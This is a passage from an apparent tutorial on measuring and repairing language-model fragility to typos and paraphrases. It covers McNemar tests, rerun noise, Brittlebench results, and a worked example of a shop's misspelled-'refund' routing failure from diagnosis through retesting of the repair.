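In the example, paraphrasing leaves accuracy at 75% even though two of the four messages flip. Tran reports the same effect on a larger scale in a preview of a study that uses *perturber* on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. Swapping confusable words, such as "of" and "off", lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points. The net change was close to zero on every model, even though around fifty answers changed on each. If all fifty were flips and a model lost the average 0.85 points, the swaps broke about 30 answers and fixed about 20.

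For comparison, realistic typos lowered scores by an average of 2.30 points, repeated letters by 1.88 and doubled spaces by 0.34. Tran also lists twelve questions that a model answered correctly only before the edit. When "of" became "off" in a question asking which option is not a form of precipitation, the answer changed from wind to snow. Doubling some of the spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed the answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

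Tran picked these examples to show that such failures happen, so they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are. The scorer compares the probabilities of the answer options, so when two are almost equal, a tiny shift can change which option comes first. Some of the fifty changes may therefore come from questions where the model gave the top two options nearly equal probability before the perturbation.

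### A paired test on the shop's flips

The shop has 29 flips in one direction and 13 in the other. If paraphrasing had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 42 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 29 to 13:

p = 2 × (C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 13)) / 2⁴² ≈ 0.02

C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 42, and the factor of 2 covers uneven splits in both directions. The test ignores the 448 messages whose outcome didn't change. In Python:

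```python
from math import comb

def mcnemar(b, c):
    n = b + c
    tail = sum(comb(n, k) for k in range(min(b, c) + 1)) / 2 ** n
    return min(1, 2 * tail)

mcnemar(29, 13)      # 0.0195
```

A p-value of 0.02 is fairly good evidence of a real loss, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. For that the team needs a standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of each message:

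SE = √(((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²) / N) ≈ 1.3 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.8 points, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The loss could be too small to matter or large enough to need fixing.

The test is sensitive because it compares each message with its own paraphrase. If the team treated 90% and 86.7% as results from two unrelated sets of messages, the standard error would rise to 2.0 points and the p-value to about 0.11. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. Two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing, but by 8 points with it.

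If the team has several paraphrases of each message, it can't count them as separate items, because paraphrases of a fragile message tend to fail together. It can instead average the results for each message and use a paired bootstrap, which draws 490 messages at random with replacement, recalculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times:

```python
import random

def loss_interval(losses, rounds=10_000, seed=0):
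    rng = random.Random(seed)
    n = len(losses)
    means = sorted(sum(rng.choices(losses, k=n)) / n for _ in range(rounds))
    return means[int(0.025 * rounds)], means[int(0.975 * rounds)]
```

Each entry in `losses` is the score on an original message minus the average score on its paraphrases. With one paraphrase per message, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as the formula.

### Rerunning the unchanged messages

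The team runs the model again on the 490 original messages to find out how many answers flip without any perturbation. Ten answers go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Since the input is identical, all 20 flips come from randomness in the model or in the system that runs it.

Chance therefore causes flips but, on average, no net loss of accuracy, because two runs on the same messages have the same expected accuracy. The exact tie is a coincidence. With 20 chance flips, those in one direction would outnumber those in the other by ten or more in about 4% of reruns.

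In the rerun, 4.1% of the answers flip even without a paraphrase, so the 8.6% flip rate in the paraphrase test greatly overstates the effect of wording. The difference, about 22 flips, is a rough estimate of how many the paraphrases cause.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise on many systems but may not remove it. It also tests a different configuration if the shop's live system uses a higher temperature. Cho and colleagues conclude that variation between runs isn't a major concern. That may be true of an average over many tests, but most of the real faults they rechecked didn't recur every time. A team that wants to examine individual failures should therefore measure the variation.

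### Sampling noise and rerun noise

Wang separates these two sources of chance. Data noise, or sampling noise, comes from testing one set of questions and not another that would have been just as suitable. Prediction noise, or rerun noise, comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If A is the score on question x in a run with random seed ε, the law of total variance splits the variance in two:

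Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ[Var_ε(A)]

The first term is the variance between questions after averaging over runs, and the second is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only the second term, the rerun noise. If the shop cared only about these 490 messages, it could ignore sampling noise, but it wants to know about future customers.

A rerun measures the second term directly. If the model has probability r of getting a message right, two runs differ with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice the rerun variance. The shop's rerun flip rate of 4.1% therefore means an average rerun variance of about 0.02 per message. If the paraphrases are equally noisy, rerun noise makes up roughly half of the variance in the shop's comparison, and averaging over several runs would make the estimate more precise:

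| Messages | Runs of each text | Total model runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 1 | 980 | 1.31 points |
| 490 | 5 | 4,900 | 1.03 points |
| 490 | 10 | 9,800 | 0.99 points |
| 980 | 1 | 1,960 | 0.93 points |

As with extra paraphrases, adding messages helps more than rerunning the same ones. But new messages need labels, paraphrases and a review, while a rerun needs no human work.

Rerun noise often matters more when two models are compared. Wang analysed more than 100,000 such pairs and found that it was typically larger than sampling noise. In one comparison of two training methods on 500 software tasks, averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of a model) raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Which kind of noise is larger depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, rerun noise was larger at a temperature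 of 0.8 and sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for published results that lack item-level data. For many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to the standard error of one model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/N). For the shop, this gives 1.36 points, close to the 1.31 calculated from the flips. However, the rule was derived from comparisons between models and may not hold for every perturbation.

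The same calculations show how small an effect the test can detect. At a flip rate of 8.6%, a one-point loss would need about 3,300 messages to reach p = 0.05, and about 6,700 for an 80% chance of reaching it. Finding no significant loss on 490 messages therefore doesn't rule out a small one.

### Which failures recur

The rerun shows how many flips to expect from chance, but not which flips are due to chance. To find out, the team runs the model ten more times on both versions of each of the 29 messages that went from right to wrong. It counts a failure as recurring if the model gets the original right at least eight times and the paraphrase wrong at least eight times. A model that was right half the time on both texts would meet this standard in 0.3% of cases.

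Of the 29 failures, 17 recur. The other 12 are close to the ten the team expected from rerunning the unchanged messages. The team doesn't count the first run because it picked these messages for failing in that run, so including it would make the failures look more consistent than they are.

The 17 failures are a list of cases to investigate, and the estimated loss remains 16. The team can't subtract the 13 repairs from 17, because it hasn't tested whether the repairs recur. It will also have missed some messages that the model usually gets wrong but happened to get right the first time. It would have to repeat all 490 to find those.

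### Testing many perturbations

A team that tries enough perturbations will eventually find one that seems to matter. Suppose it tests 20 that have no effect. Each has a 5% chance of producing p < 0.05, so if the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

Holm's method keeps the overall risk of a false positive across the tests at 5%. With m tests, the team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The shop's paraphrase result of 0.0195 passes if it is the smaller of two p-values, where the limit is 0.025, but fails if it is the smallest of three, where the limit is 0.0167. The team should therefore decide before testing which perturbations count as its main tests, and use new messages to confirm anything it finds by exploring.

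The team can check its procedure by comparing pairs of unchanged reruns. About 5% of the pairs should give p < 0.05, or slightly fewer with an exact test. If many more do, something other than ordinary randomness varies between the runs, such as an update to the provider's model. Wang ran a similar check on pairs of models that differed only in their random training seed. Significant differences were more common than expected on the NQ benchmark and less common on HellaSwag.

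Perturbation tests are usually compared against the same results on the original text, so the errors in their measured effects are related. If the shop's model got six more originals right by chance, every perturbation would appear to lower the score by 1.2 more points. Averaging several runs on the originals reduces this error for all the tests.

Reporting only the largest of several losses also exaggerates the effect. If six perturbations have no effect and their estimated losses are independent, each with a standard error of 1.3 points, the largest estimated loss will average about 1.7 points.

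### What Brittlebench found

Brittlebench shows how these choices affect published numbers. In the revision dated October 23, 2026, Romanou and colleagues test eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA), using prompts without worked examples. They run Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and the largest loss in each class of perturbation, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks.

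| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
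| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by at least 6 points, while the effect of padding ranged from under 1 point to over 21. Paraphrasing raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models, but each kind of paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by more than 4 points.

These numbers are for the most damaging perturbation in each class. Claude's 6.49-point loss comes from inserting runs of spaces into the text. Typos lower its score by 4.28 points, even at Brittlebench's heavy default settings, and its average loss over the six word-level changes is 3.2 points. GPT-5's largest loss, 9.32 points, comes from typos, but its average loss is 5.5 points. The averages are a better measure of the typical effect of messy text.

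The revision also gives confidence intervals, which for word-level changes run from 4.22 to 10.12 points for Claude and from 4.08 to 17.22 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues calculated them by resampling the six benchmarks, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks and don't measure rerun noise. None of the intervals for a loss goes below zero, even for paraphrases that raised a model's accuracy, so an interval above zero isn't evidence of harm here.

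The reported losses also differ between versions of the paper. Tran cites losses of up to 12% from an earlier version, while the October revision reports up to about 21%.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the rankings most, with average rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. This is good evidence that small differences between models are unreliable, but without reruns we can't tell how many of these changes would have happened by chance. Closely matched models can easily swap places, and with six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation only to 0.94.

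### Intensity, combinations and longer answers

When Romanou and colleagues increased the perturbation intensity for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, padding had less regular effects than typos. Extra spaces and line breaks caused little change or small fluctuations, but more quotation marks caused sharp losses. Detecting this pattern requires testing at more than one intensity.

In a test of Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions, most pairs of perturbations lowered accuracy more than either perturbation alone. Some pairs lowered it by up to about 45%, and reversing the order of the perturbations often changed the result. The test covered only one model and one benchmark, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

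The largest losses occurred in programming. With word-level changes, Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval fell from 37.20% to 0.92%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models copied damaged words into their code, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which made it impossible to run, so these scores don't show that the models failed to understand the task. The effects on GSM8K's maths problems varied more. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 44.58 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.52, while added context raised Llama's score by 11.83.

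Written-out reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more than its robustness. Romanou and colleagues tested the model with and without it on 83,870 questions. The model answered 3,413 questions correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 only without it, a net gain of 2.3 points (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). But the average accuracy loss from typos, deleted common words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. With this many questions, even that 0.41-point reduction is statistically significant (p = 0.006), though it is too small to matter much in practice.

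The perturbations also lowered an LLM judge's ratings of the reasoning by two to three points out of 100, and better-rated reasoning was more often correct. Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the perturbation leaves it intact. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because models may both reason better and answer correctly more often on easy questions.

Claude's accuracy without reasoning or perturbations is 92.00% in this comparison but 78.64% in the main results. The comparison pools all the questions, so large benchmarks count for more, and it leaves out replies whose answers the scorer couldn't extract. The same three kinds of perturbation lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, nearly twice the 2.79 points in this comparison. Some of the difference may come from answers the scorer couldn't extract, a problem Hua and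 colleagues found in other benchmarks.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from the difficulty of the questions. They use the same law as Wang, but replace reruns with perturbations. As before, pᵢ is the share of variants of question i that the model gets right, and p̄ is the average of all the pᵢ. The two parts are:

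question variance = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² = average of pᵢ² − p̄²

prompt variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p̄ − average of pᵢ²

Adding the question variance and the prompt variance cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves p̄(1 − p̄), which is the total variance of a score that is either 0 or 1. The brittleness score is the prompt variance divided by the total. In the example with four messages, p̄ is 0.6875, the question variance is 0.074 and the prompt variance is 0.141, so the brittleness score is 0.141 / 0.215, or about 65%.

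The prompt accounts for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than 25% for the two commercial models. The share is above half for MMLU and GPQA and lower for the other four benchmarks.

A model can have a higher brittleness score than another without being less robust. Suppose model A gets every question right in 90% of variants, while model B gets half the questions right in 90% of variants and the other half in 10%. Both have a prompt variance of 0.09, so their answers are equally unstable. But A has no variation between questions, so its brittleness score is 100%, while B's is 36%.

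This also complicates comparing benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares for MMLU and GPQA to many models having reached similar levels on them, which leaves robustness as the main difference. Guessing could also produce high shares. If a model doesn't know the answers to a set of hard questions and its guesses change with the wording, almost all of the variance will appear to come from the prompt.

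A harsher set of perturbations also raises the score automatically, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, so they compare models only within the same set. If the variants are meant to represent a wider range of possible wordings, their number matters too. With few variants, each pᵢ is imprecise, and the formula counts part of that imprecision as a difference between questions. Wang's correction for repeated runs can be adapted here by multiplying the prompt variance by K/(K − 1) for K variants and subtracting the increase from the question variance. With the four variants in the example, this raises the brittleness score from 65% to 87%. For Brittlebench, which has 15 perturbations and the original, the correction is small.

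Rerun noise affects the score in the opposite direction. A complete split has three parts, for questions, prompts and runs:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, P is the perturbation and R is the run. Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once on each version of a question, so they can't separate variation due to the perturbation from rerun noise. They assume rerun noise is negligible and call their prompt share an upper bound.

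The shop's data show how far such a bound can be from the true value. With one original and one paraphrase of each message, the prompt variance is proportional to the number of flips. The paraphrases produced 42 flips, but rerunning the unchanged messages produced 20, so chance could account for almost half of the variance that the formula assigns to the prompt. Running every version a second time would let a tester estimate the variance that comes from rerunning and subtract it.

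## Deciding whether a failure is a real vulnerability

After the reruns, the shop has 17 messages that its model classifies correctly in the customer's words and wrongly in the paraphrase almost every time. The reviewers accepted the paraphrases and the team has checked the scoring, so these failures are real, but they aren't necessarily worth fixing. A failure is a vulnerability if it follows a pattern that will affect other messages, someone will send such messages, and the mistake does some harm. As before, the shop's numbers are invented.

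### Shrinking the edit

A paraphrase changes several words at once, and often only one of the changes matters. The team can find it by undoing the changes one at a time and restoring a change only if the failure disappears without it:

```python
from difflib import SequenceMatcher

def shrink(source, perturbed, fails):
    a, b = source.split(), perturbed.split()
    edits = [e for e in SequenceMatcher(None, a, b).get_opcodes() if e[0] != "equal"]

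    def build(kept):                              # the source with only these edits
        words, position = [], 0
        for _, a1, a2, b1, b2 in kept:
            words += a[position:a1] + b[b1:b2]
            position = a2
        return " ".join(words + a[position:])

    kept = edits
    for edit in edits:
        fewer = [e for e in kept if e != edit]
        if fewer and fails(build(fewer)):
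            kept = fewer                          # the failure didn't need this edit
    return build(kept)
```

The function `fails` runs the model ten times on a text and returns true if at least eight answers are wrong. Suppose a customer wrote "i returned the kettle last week, when do i get my refund", and the model answers "other" to the paraphrase "i sent the kettle back last week, when will i get my refubd".

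| Change undone | Text tested | Still fails? |
|---|---|---|
| "sent" | i returned the kettle back last week, when will i get my refubd | Yes |
| "back" | i returned the kettle last week, when will i get my refubd | Yes |
| "will" | i returned the kettle last week, when do i get my refubd | Yes |

The last text differs from the customer's message by one letter, so the misspelling alone causes the failure. If a failure needed two changes together, the function would keep both. The intermediate texts can read oddly, but someone should check that the final text is still valid.

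When the team shrinks all 17 paraphrases, the only edit left in 11 of them is a misspelled "refund", such as "refubd" or "refnd". The other six have no edit in common. The paraphrases contain typos because the generator's instructions were to write the way a customer types on a phone.

Zhang and colleagues find the word a decision depends on by removing each word in turn, which is also one of the ways TextAttack ranks words for a search. When they perturbed the text, the most influential word changed in 47.5% of cases for BERT and 8.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, so the method is steadier on the larger, newer model. The shop needs probabilities from its provider to use this method.

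### Fresh messages and a matched control

People can find a pattern in almost any 17 failures, and the team noticed this one only after looking at them. A wording that breaks one message may also do nothing to the next. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models on many phrasings of the same tasks and found that a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability in an example's results came from the particular combination of phrasing and example. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) similarly found no type of perturbation that was systematically harder than the others, and describes them as different sources of noise. Both results concern broad kinds of change, so a model could still have trouble with one particular word.

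To find out, the team takes 100 new refund-class messages that contain the word "refund" and that the model classifies correctly. It makes two versions of each. In the first, `slip` misspells "refund", using a new seed for each message so that the misspellings vary. The second is a control, with the same kind of slip at the same position in another word of similar length. The model misclassifies 31 of the messages with a misspelled "refund" and four of the controls.

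Without the control, the 31 failures might only mean that the model handles typos badly. The difference of 27 percentage points has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17 to 37 points. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, or to the way the team picked the original failures, because the messages are new.

Romanou and colleagues also found that the effect of a perturbation depends strongly on which part of the prompt it changes. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) found differences in robustness between parts such as the instruction, the examples and the output format. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants and attributed stable performance largely to specialist terms and explicit action words, and "refund" in a customer's message to a shop is arguably both.

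"Refund" largely determines the class and "kettle" doesn't, so comparing them can't show that "refund" is more fragile than other important words. The team should also misspell "parcel" in delivery messages. If the model fails about as often as it does with "refund", the weakness affects important words in general, and a repair for "refund" alone would be too narrow.

### Frequency and cost

The 11 failures can't tell the team how often customers misspell "refund", because a language model wrote those typos. The team searches a month's messages for words one slip away from "refund", reads the matches and finds 300 among 50,000 messages, or 0.6%. It can then estimate how many more messages go to the wrong queue because of the misspelling:

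extra errors = messages × share with the misspelling × (failure rate − control failure rate)

50,000 × 0.006 × (0.31 − 0.04) = 81 a month

The model would misroute about 93 of the 300 messages, but about 12 of those errors would also occur if the slip were in another word. The confidence interval of 17 to 37 points corresponds to 50 to 110 extra errors a month.

The whole month is worth searching because a small sample gives a less precise estimate. Three misspellings in a sample of 500 messages would also be 0.6%, but the 95% interval for the share would run from about 0.1% to 1.7%. The estimated number of extra errors could then be anywhere from fewer than 20 to more than 230.

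The shop has already processed those 300 messages, so the team can look up where they went. If only 20 reached the wrong queue, the typos from `slip` are probably harder to understand than the ones customers make, and the team should judge the failure by those 20 messages.

The harm from an error depends on what happens next. Suppose staff need two minutes to move a message to the right queue, and the customer waits an extra day for an answer. Correcting the 81 errors then takes staff less than three hours a month, and the delays annoy 81 customers. A much rarer failure could matter more. If a typo in a name caused the order model to show one customer another's address, a single case a year might justify a repair.

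### Whether people would accept the text

Message logs can show how often accidents happen, but they are a poor guide to attacks that nobody has tried yet. For attacks, researchers have instead asked people whether the altered texts are believable. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest such study at the time. The study used nine word-replacement attacks from TextAttack against DistilBERT models that classified film and service reviews as positive or negative. Between them, 378 participants saw more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. Each participant saw nine altered texts, one from each attack.

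| Measure | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose the correct sentiment | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Participants thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

In the paper, people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But they also disagreed with the label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. The results also varied greatly by attack: people chose the correct sentiment 55.4% of the time with BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing, and 85.9% of the time with TextFooler, nearly as often as for the originals.

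When participants knew how many words had changed, they identified 52% of the altered words. Changing more words made participants more suspicious of a text and made the text less clear, but didn't significantly affect whether they chose the correct sentiment. The suspicion rates are probably higher than in everyday reading, because participants knew from the questionnaire that a program had altered some texts. The attacks and models are several years old, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

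Newer rewrites can be much more convincing. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models were told to alter personal statements but keep the meaning. Another 349 people rated how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the original. The versions written by people scored worse than the originals, and the study excluded the 70 lowest-rated of them (about 24%) but none of the language models' versions. The ratings measure plausibility, not whether readers can spot an altered text, but they suggest that attackers no longer have to choose between awkward synonyms and writing everything themselves.

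Naturalness matters only if a person reads the text. Spam has to convince its recipient, so an awkward message may fail even if it gets past the filter. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the system and the threat. A failure on "refubd" matters to the shop because customers type it, even though it would look altered to many readers.

### When someone wants the failure

The frequency calculation applies only when nobody is trying to cause the error. An attacker needs only one input that works, however rare it is in ordinary messages, and can then reuse or share it.

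Rarity alone is not a good reason to dismiss a security problem, but the possible harm still matters. A customer who tricks the model gains little if staff read every message in the refund queue, but if the model approved refunds by itself, the same failure could cost the shop money every time, even if the message was unnatural. An attacker also has to find out which attempts succeeded, so limiting repeated attempts makes the search harder.

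Misspelling "refund" sends messages away from the refund queue. Few customers would want that, so the shop can judge this failure by how often it happens.

### Ways to repair the failure

In ordinary software, a failing test usually leads a programmer to the code that needs fixing. Terragni points out that a language model has no such code to find, because the cause may lie in billions of parameters. A team can change the software around the model, for example by improving the prompt or filtering the outputs, or train the model further.

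The shop's simplest repair is to correct the input. A few lines of code can replace words one typo away from "refund" before the model receives the message. The code has to leave real words alone, so it will miss "defund", which is one key away on a phone. A broader approach, called self-denoising, is to have a language model clean up the text first. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared several methods on classification tasks and found that self-denoising worked best on average, while another method, perplexity smoothing, made performance worse. Self-denoising adds processing to every message, and a model that rewrites the input can also change what the customer asked for.

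The shop could instead change the prompt by warning the model about typos or adding a few misspelled examples. Examples don't always make a model less sensitive to wording. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) gave four examples to models without instruction training. The examples raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 0.434 to 0.660, but on its worst prompt the model still did slightly worse than the best versions trained on several prompts. Longer prompts also cost more on every call, whereas training is a one-time cost.

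Training on perturbed data is the most ambitious repair, and its results are mixed. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four models on about 123,000 instructions, some of which had misspellings or had words deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted. On a fully perturbed version of BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 54.9 before this training, 50.6 after training on clean instructions, and 54.8 after training with half the instructions perturbed. The perturbed data prevented a loss but added no robustness beyond what the model already had.

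### Whether gains carry over to other perturbations

A repaired model may have learned to handle only the edits it trained on. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) trained models on tests of specific language skills and found that simple training generalised poorly to unseen skills and types of test. It also made the models worse at their general task, although mixing in ordinary examples reduced the damage.

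Recent studies have mostly tested whether gains carry over to new tasks or datasets, which is a different question. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. Training on several prompts helped the small models considerably. For example, with one prompt per training batch, Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst prompt rose from 0.210 to 0.363. But the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40–57% of performance across the methods they tested. One method, PPCL, trains a model to give similar answers to different phrasings. It made both Llama models more consistent than any other method did on held-out examples from the training tasks. This advantage disappeared on new tasks, where PPCL left Llama 3.2 1B less consistent than the other methods that train on several prompts did.

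Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, report a more encouraging result for summaries. They trained a model on news articles to keep the meaning of each part of a summary stable, then tested it on medical papers. Paraphrasing the papers changed its score by 6.6%, compared with 11.6% and 13.9% for models trained with two earlier methods. The dataset was new, but the method was designed to handle paraphrases, as well as typos and synonyms.

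*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) has a similar limit. It trained code models on perturbations such as typos and synonyms, but tested each model trained on a single perturbation only on changes at the same level. For example, a model trained on typos was tested on other changes to letters but not on paraphrases.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues compared four methods for improving robustness on eight models and 52 tasks, and tested whether the gains held under several kinds of data shift. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that this study found no consistent gain from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute, even when the training data included varied prompts.

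Zhou and colleagues propose a different repair. They found that random perturbations often push a model's internal scores in the same direction on average, so subtracting a constant can move them back:

corrected score = original score − b

A single b would fix most of the errors if typos lowered the score for "refund" by about the same amount in every message, but not if they lowered it in some messages and raised it in others. In the experiments, the correction helped in some cases and not in others. For changes in prompt format, the correction was fitted on one set of formats and tested on another, and a retest needs the same separation.

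### Retesting the repair

The shop decides to correct misspellings of "refund" automatically. Before anyone writes the correction, a colleague sets aside some transformations and new messages for the retest. The repair covers the slips that `slip` makes. The held-out tests include "re fund", "myrefund" and words with two slips, as well as misspellings of other words that customers use to ask for their money back. Each row in the table uses 100 messages:

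| Change to the message | Errors before the repair | Errors after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| One slip in "refund" | 30 | 3 |
| "Refund" split, merged or with two slips | 34 | 27 |
| One slip in "return" or "money" | 18 | 18 |
| One slip in a less important word | 4 | 4 |
| None | 2 | 2 |

If the team had tested only the first row, it would have reported that the repair removed 90% of the errors. The second and third rows show that the model is still weak on important words damaged in other ways. The last row matters because a corrector can also damage messages that were fine before.

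The team keeps the repair because it takes little effort and does no visible harm. If the team now extends the correction to "re fund", the second row is no longer a held-out test, and the next retest needs a transformation that nobody used to improve the repair. The team saves the six failures without a pattern as test cases. Terragni recommends rerunning such tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and watching whether the failure rate drifts.

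### From a reported failure to a decision

1. Ask people who haven't seen the original to answer the changed input. Drop the failure if the expected answer no longer holds.
2. Read both replies in full, and correct the score if the model's answer didn't change.
3. Run both versions ten more times, and set the failure aside if it seldom recurs.
4. Shrink the edit, then check that the smallest text that still fails is valid.
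5. Write down the suspected pattern and test it on fresh messages with new seeds, next to an equal edit elsewhere in the text. If both edits fail about equally often, look for a general weakness to such edits.
6. Count how often the edit occurs in real messages, and look up what happened to them.
7. Multiply the number of extra errors by the cost of each.
8. Ask who would gain from causing the failure. If someone would, search for inputs that work and ignore how rare they are in normal use.
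9. Decide whether to repair the failure, send such messages to a person or accept the risk, and record why.
10. Retest any repair on new messages, with transformations that nobody used to build it and with unchanged text.
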